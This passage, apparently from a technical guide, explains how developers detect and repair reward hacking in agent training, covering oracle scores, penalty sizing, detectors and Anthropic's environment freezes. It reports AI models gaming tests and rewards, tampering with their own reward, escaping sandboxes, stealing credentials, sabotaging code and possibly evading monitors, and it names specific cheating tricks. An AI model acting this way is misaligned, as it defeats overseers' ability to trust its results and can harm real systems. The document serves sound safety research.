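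A second set of attempts should solve the task in different ways, for example in small steps, in a single script, or by making a mistake and recovering. If the step reward ranks some of these successes below failed attempts, it penalises valid work. DiscoPO's rule of one analysis step per turn would fail this test. Zeng, Liu and Lin reduce the problem in their benchmark by checking programs mainly through their external interfaces, so a correct solution can have any internal structure.

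During training, the developer needs to know whether the step reward still predicts success. To check, the developer can regularly run the current policy on a sample of tasks, letting each attempt finish, and compute the step reward's AUC within each task. This is how often the step reward ranks a passing attempt above a failing one. With 200 independent pairs, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the developer can't tell a weak signal from none with a small sample. In the experiment by Yao and colleagues, average agreement ranged from 53.9% to 70.1% during training, and a single measurement at the start would not have shown this variation.

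The last test compares the step reward with outcome-only training that uses the same total computation, including extra continuations, judge calls and any stronger model that writes rubrics or labels. If the step reward doubles the computation per attempt, the outcome-only run should get twice as many attempts. On a task that the policy solves 5% of the time, increasing the group size from 8 to 16 raises the chance that a group contains both successes and failures from 34% to 56%, which may help more than the step reward. Both versions should use a well-tuned KL penalty and fresh attempts for every update. Each also needs several training runs, because many of the gains reported for agents are only one or two points.

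## Watching the reward during training and repairing it

Tests run before training show how a scorer scores the starting policy's outputs, but every update changes the policy, so the developer also needs evidence from the training run. The training reward alone isn't enough, because it rises both when the policy learns the task and when it learns to exploit the scorer.

### What to record

The most useful addition is an oracle score, a more trusted measure of success that the algorithm does not optimise. The developer regularly scores rollouts from the current policy with both the training scorer and the oracle. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers always report both scores together. For the coding agent, the oracle could be a larger set of tests kept out of the reward, plus a person who reads the patches that pass one set but fail the other. For the browsing agent, it could be a person's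 judgement of the final database and the agent's actions.

If both scores are 1 or 0, their averages over the same $n$ rollouts differ by

$$\bar{r} - \bar{r}^* = \frac{FP - FN}{n}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward and $\bar{r}^*$ the average oracle score. A widening gap therefore means that false positives are growing faster than false negatives. A gap of zero doesn't prove that the scorer is accurate, since the two kinds of error can cancel out, so it is worth recording both counts.

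The oracle can be expensive to run, which limits the sample size. With 200 rollouts, half of them successful, the margin of error on the oracle score is about 7 percentage points. The gap between the scorer and the oracle can be measured more precisely because both score the same rollouts. If the scorer makes 20 false positives and no other errors, the gap is 10 points, give or take about 4. When the oracle is a program that runs quickly, it can score every rollout. Egashira and colleagues ran theirs on all 256 rollouts for each update.

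The developer should also test the policy on tasks outside the training set. If the oracle score keeps rising on the training tasks but stalls on the others, the policy is more likely to be memorising tasks than exploiting the scorer. Results for individual tasks matter too, because averages can hide losses. Gupta and Joshi describe mathematics models, trained to agree with their own most common answers, that lost 21.6% of problems and learned only 0.7%, even though their average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

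Finally, someone has to read rollouts that earned a high reward, including some chosen at random. If an exploit accounts for a share $q$ of rewarded rollouts, a reader who samples $n$ of them at random will see it at least once with probability $1 - (1-q)^n$. Reading fifty rollouts gives a 92% chance of finding an exploit that accounts for 5% of rewarded rollouts, but only a 39% chance if it accounts for 1%.

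### Rising reward, falling success

An invented run of the coding agent shows the usual sign of trouble:

| Step | Training reward | Oracle score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| 300 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

The reward and the oracle score both rise until step 100. After that, the reward keeps rising while the oracle score levels off and then falls, so a developer who watched only the reward would miss the decline.

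Reward and accuracy can diverge much further in real runs. In one mathematics experiment that Gupta and Joshi survey, a policy's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while its reward rose. That policy was also learning from its own majority answers, so if most of them shared a mistake, nothing outside the policy could correct it.

A flat oracle score has several possible causes. If nearly every rollout earns full reward, GRPO has little to learn from. If the rewards still vary while the oracle score falls, the updates may be reinforcing the wrong behaviour. The share of groups with identical rewards helps distinguish these cases. Gupta and Joshi advise against relying on entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's outputs are, as a sign of healthy training.

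It is best to write down the conditions for a pause before the run starts, because promising results can make people reluctant to stop. For the run above, the developer might pause if the gap exceeds its starting value by 0.10 at two checks in a row, or if the oracle score drops 0.07 below its best. Either rule would pause the run at step 300, and more frequent checks would probably pause it sooner. In an experiment with biases planted in judges, policies began exploiting them after 68 to 478 steps, so even a check every 100 steps can come late. The developer should save the model at least as often as the checks, or there may be no version from before the exploitation to return to.

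### Finding exploits in individual rollouts

A gap between two averages shows that something is wrong, but not what is wrong or which rollouts are responsible. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EVILGENIE*, compared three ways of finding those rollouts. They gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems in a folder that also contained the tests and the program that runs them, so agents could write the expected answers into their code or edit the test files. The researchers hid up to 30% of each problem's tests, watched for changes to the test files, and asked language models to judge the final code. People reviewed whatever these methods flagged.

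The first two rows below cover 462 solutions from three agents, and the last covers 308 solutions from two of them:

| Detector | Exploits found | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | 7 reward hacks and 3 partial solutions built around the tests | Flagged 4 honest mistakes; 4 hacks passed every test |
| Changes to test files | 1 edited test program | Flagged 5 agents that deleted test files after finishing |
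| GPT-5 as judge | Nearly all confirmed hacks | 3 false alarms and 2 misses |

The honest mistakes were slow programs and a missed edge case. But three of Claude's partial solutions passed both the visible and hidden tests because the problem's tests covered too few kinds of input. The file check covered only edits and deletions, so it could not detect answers written into the code.

The judge did best, but it was tested on only about a dozen hacks. It missed two, both on problems with incorrect tests, which it could not see. The researchers also assumed that solutions no detector had flagged were honest, so the judge may have missed more. These were short contest programs. For longer tasks, Gabor and colleagues cite figures from the evaluation group METR, which missed 16.7% of hacks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs. METR found hacking in 18 of 789 runs. At those rates, only about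 30% of flagged runs would be real hacks.

Comparing rollouts helps a language model detect hacks somewhat better. Gupta and Joshi cover a test on artificial hacks in which showing a model ten rollouts together raised its detection score from 0.45 to 0.63, where 1 is perfect. For "semantic" hacks, the score stayed between 0 and 0.4.

### Qwen's behaviour monitor

A detector can also become part of the reward. *The Verification Horizon* describes one such monitor, which the Qwen team built for its coding agents. For every rollout, the system records the agent's commands, network connections, operations on the repository's history, opened and edited files, and final patch. The monitor then searches this record for known shortcuts.

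Each entry in the system's list of patterns specifies the evidence to look for, the kind of leak it would indicate, and the response. The list covers actions such as searching for the original pull request, opening the maintainers' changes online, or looking up a commit by its identifier. When a rollout matches a high-risk pattern, the system applies a token-level penalty. In principle, this can penalize the command that fetched the answer without penalizing the useful work around it.

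The team updates the list of known shortcuts during training. After each interval, it samples rollouts from the current policy, giving priority to those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. A language-model agent reads them for new shortcuts, and the team adds any that recur to the list and uses the new version in the next round. Reading the rollouts that passed matters most, because an unknown shortcut that earns a reward won't trigger the existing monitor.

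The improvement over training on test results alone appeared on all three benchmarks. Each cell gives the result without the monitor, then with it:

| Benchmark | Attempts with a flagged shortcut | Flagged passes | Clean passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 51.49% → 2.13% | 41.35% → 0.70% | 36.49% → 64.98% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 31.19% → 1.59% | 23.76% → 0.84% | 50.73% → 66.33% |
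| SWE-bench Pro | 30.60% → 0.20% | 20.61% → 0.13% | 33.43% → 50.27% |
| Average | 37.76% → 1.31% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 40.22% → 60.53% |

These averages imply that about 65% of the first agent's unflagged attempts passed, compared with 61% of the second agent's. The rise in clean passes therefore comes from the second agent working honestly much more often. It does not seem to have become better at honest work. (The comparison is rough, because the first agent may have saved its shortcuts for particular tasks.)

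The monitor also labelled which passes were clean, so those passes may include exploits it missed. A fairer test would have people, or a detector not used in training, check a sample of the clean passes.

### How large a penalty must be

A monitor that misses some exploits can leave them profitable. Suppose a pass earns 1, an honest failure earns 0, and the monitor catches a share $c$ of exploits and subtracts a penalty $P$ from each. An exploit that always passes the tests then earns $1 - cP$ on average. For this to be worse than an honest failure, the penalty has to satisfy

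$$P > \frac{1}{c}$$

A developer might only cancel the reward when an exploit is caught, which means $P = 1$. With $c = 0.9$, the exploit still earns 0.1 on average. Under GRPO, if a group contains one caught exploit and seven honest failures, all eight rewards are 0 and there is no update. If the exploit is missed, it gets an advantage of +2.65, so the policy learns only from the misses.

Larger penalties do more harm when the monitor flags honest passes by mistake. If the monitor catches half the exploits, $P$ must exceed 2. If it also flags a tenth of honest passes, a penalty of 2 cuts the average reward for honest passes from 1 to 0.8, and each wrongly flagged pass earns −1, less than a failure.

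Both effects appeared when researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on LeetCode programming problems. A flaw in the set-up let the model's answer replace the function that ran the tests. The untrained model exploited or tried to exploit this flaw in 0.09% of its responses. In every run without a safeguard, the model learned to exploit it within about 100 steps, and afterwards the models did so 79% of the time. The researchers then tried either penalizing flagged answers by an amount equal to the reward for a correct solution or removing them from the update. They ran each version three times.

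With a perfect monitor, both methods worked. The exploit rate was about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with removal, and the models solved slightly more problems than models trained without the flaw. With imperfect monitors, penalties prevented exploitation more reliably, but the models learned less about programming. Hacking rose above 20% in four runs that used removal and in one that used a penalty. The monitor in the penalty run was 90% accurate. Exploits it caught still received 0.5 for correct formatting, and those it missed received 3.5, so the average reward for an exploit was 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8, compared with 0.5 for most wrong answers.

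Removing flagged answers can also fail because it leaves few examples in each update. In one run, the monitor eventually discarded more than half of all answers, so the exploits it missed had a large influence on each update.

A monitor's overall accuracy poorly predicted how well it protected against hacking. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations, was only 80% accurate during training, yet penalising the behaviour it flagged kept the hacking rate at 0%. A judge based on Claude Haiku 4.5 was right only about half the time, but it caught 85% to 95% of exploits, and the penalty based on it still gave some protection. In runs where hacking broke out, monitors lost about 16 percentage points of accuracy over the course of training. In one of these runs, the policy had begun writing much longer answers, which were harder for the judge to assess. There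 were too few runs to prove that the policies had learned to evade the monitors, but developers who penalise flagged behaviour should expect some pressure towards evasion.

### A judge that only audits

One precaution is to keep at least one detector out of the reward, so that training does not push the policy to fool it. *WebHarbor* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used two such detectors. It built working copies of 153 websites and trained a 4-billion-parameter browsing agent on them, with the same reward as OpenWebRL, a format check followed by GPT-4.1's verdict.

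The first check is a program written for each task. It compares the site's database before and after the attempt to check that the agent made the requested changes and no others. It can also test the final answer and the pages visited. The agent cannot alter the stored evidence. The program takes about four seconds per attempt, so it can score training rollouts as a diagnostic.

The second check is a judge agent that audits the program. It can read the rollout, the task's grading criteria, both versions of the database, the website's code, and the program's own code and verdict. It reports whether the policy succeeded, the policy failed, or a defect made the task impossible, and it flags any disagreement with the program. Because the judge cannot change the program's verdict, the developer can use disagreements to decide which check or task to inspect without giving the policy a new target.

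The two checks gave different pictures of training on the 306 test tasks:

| Agent | Passed by the program | Passed by the audit judge | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 29.1% | 35.5% | 90.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 30.0% | 41.5% | 87.0% |

The judge's pass rate rose by 6 points and the program's by less than 1. A monitoring routine should flag a gap like this. The agent may have learned to produce attempts that look successful to language models, or the programs may reject valid solutions. Results elsewhere suggest real progress, though perhaps less than the judges' scores indicate. Success on WebArena, which programs score, rose from 26.1% to 28.8%, while success on two sets of live websites, which language models judge, rose by more than 20 points. The tasks also differ, so this contrast doesn't settle the question. Agreement is probably lower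 on ordinary tasks, because the researchers chose test tasks on which an audit agent and the programs usually agreed.

### Replacing the reward with a trusted score

If a trusted score takes too many resources to use for every training update, the developer can use it for some of them. Egashira and colleagues tried this with their arithmetic tasks, alternating between a faulty scorer and the exact one.

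How much the exact scorer helped depended on what the faulty scorer had done alone. When the faulty scorer had only stalled learning, using the exact scorer for one update in ten was usually enough to bring the policy close to its normal result, though it took longer. If it had caused a collapse instead, one in ten only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the exact scorer on every second update.

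Even then, the policy usually kept the behaviour that triggered the error and combined it with correct arithmetic. This makes sense under GRPO, because once every response contains the trigger, the faulty scorer gives them all a reward of 1 and only the exact updates still train the policy. A developer may therefore end up with an agent that does the task properly but still writes a strange phrase that a faulty scorer once rewarded.

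The method can require many trusted verdicts. With 256 rollouts per update and 500 updates, checking one update in ten requires 12,800 verdicts, and checking one in two requires 64,000. This is easy for arithmetic, but neither number is realistic for forty-turn coding attempts that an expert has to read. Choosing the right cases may help. Gupta and Joshi report a mathematics study in which correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose at random.

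Once the developer adds the trusted score to the reward, the policy can start to exploit that score's errors too. The exact arithmetic check had no errors, but a panel of judges would make some, so the developer would need another independent measure to watch.

### Rollback and repair at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) gives the most detailed account of such repairs in a commercial training run. Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview in February when staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies. Some training tasks mentioned a reviewer, but the notes also appeared in tasks that didn't. The model had also found that it could raise a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a version of the model that predated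 these habits, and changed the environments where it had learned them.

In this case the first sign was an odd habit in the text, the kind a reader can spot before benchmark scores change. With an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had discovered the tendency to hack rewards only near the end of training. The company then expanded its monitoring from a few classifiers to an automated review of every environment before and during training.

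By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them. A person had to decide what to do about each automated flag, and flags came in faster than Anthropic could repair the environments. Some runs had also accidentally trained on the model's private reasoning, which Anthropic tries to avoid because it could teach a model to hide its thinking. In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software, required rewards and environments to follow a common specification, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review.

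During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix. The problems included broken tasks and faulty configuration as well as reward hacking, so the figure does not measure reward hacking alone. Anthropic put flagged environments back into use only after repairing them. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic has been tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

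Anthropic later paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks, after disclosing that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. It added a classifier to detect attempts to escape the training environment, and modified the classifier to avoid rewarding the model for evading it. To see what such protections prevent, Anthropic also trained a model on flawed environments. That model behaved worse than the production models in simulated tests. Anthropic did not report the effect of each measure separately.

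### When an exploit spreads beyond its task

Tolerating a few cheated tasks risks more than wasted computation, because a habit rewarded in one environment can appear in others, as the notes to an imaginary reviewer show. Two Anthropic studies tested how far such habits can spread.

In a November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research, a safety organisation, taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat, through either prompts or invented documents. According to a summary of the study, the documents made up 1% of a mix with ordinary training text. They described tricks such as ending a program early with a code that signals success, or redefining equality so that every comparison returns true. The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning in coding environments that had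 been used to train Claude Sonnet 3.7, choosing ones where these tricks worked.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers had expected. It also misbehaved in ways that no task had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to share its developers' aims. As a coding agent, it tried to sabotage software, including the code for the study itself. Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, so good results on such tests are weak evidence of how a model acts with tools.

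Because the researchers had supplied the tricks, the study does not show how often a model would discover them in a normal run. In the second study, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues did not supply any tricks. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments. Anthropic had either caught models cheating in these environments during real training or found the environments exploitable in its quality review.

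The resulting model, "Hacker-Opus", pursued high scores far outside programming. In simulated security exercises, it escaped its test environment, stole credentials, and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons when a grader favoured it. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks in the same exercises, which suggests the training caused them.

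These findings have several limits. Another language model simulated the results of every tool call in the security exercises, so the model's actions had no real consequences. The model was also trained on 80 flawed environments, a much higher proportion than in a normal mix, where only some environments are flawed. Its misbehaviour also had a narrow purpose. The model appeared well behaved when a test had no clear grader, and the researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task. This narrowness makes the problem harder to detect, because standard behavioural tests barely distinguished the model from a safe one.

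Reward hacking doesn't always lead to misbehaviour this broad. The models that Yudelson and Ivanov trained to hack their rewards did not become severely misaligned. The reason is unclear because their models, environments and amount of training all differed from Anthropic's. The November 2025 study also suggests that the model's understanding of the situation matters. The model showed less of the wider misbehaviour when the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. In the LeetCode experiments, the same method gave only modest and unreliable protection against the cheating itself.

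### Whether newer models cheat less

Some newer models behave better in particular tests. In a later assessment, Anthropic simulated parts of the security incidents. One exercise had no solution within its permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5, which had been involved in the most serious incident, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the figures may not predict what they would do on real systems.

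The exercise measured willingness to break rules in pursuit of a task, which only partly overlaps with reward hacking. Anthropic also searched its training data for the origin of one fault, the tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing. It found no single cause, and the fault did not become more common over its reinforcement-learning runs. In August, Anthropic suggested that flawed environments might have contributed to the incidents. The Hacker-Opus experiment makes that plausible, but the search of the real training data did not confirm it.

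The evidence for a general decline in cheating is weaker for programming. Gabor and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 and found no significant trend over time. Anthropic's reasoning models did cheat less with each release, but every model faced the same fixed set of problems. A stronger model can solve more of those problems honestly, so it has less reason to cheat on them and may now cheat on harder tasks instead. Thaman's results fit this explanation, because all 13 models took more shortcuts when the honest route became longer. The five recent models that Roth and colleagues tested still often opened planted solutions when the prompt contained no warning.

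The same assessment gives evidence against relying on a model's stated reasoning to detect such behaviour. Anthropic tested monitors that read this reasoning, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's explanations led them to judge that nothing real was at risk. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it runs, reliably caught these behaviours.
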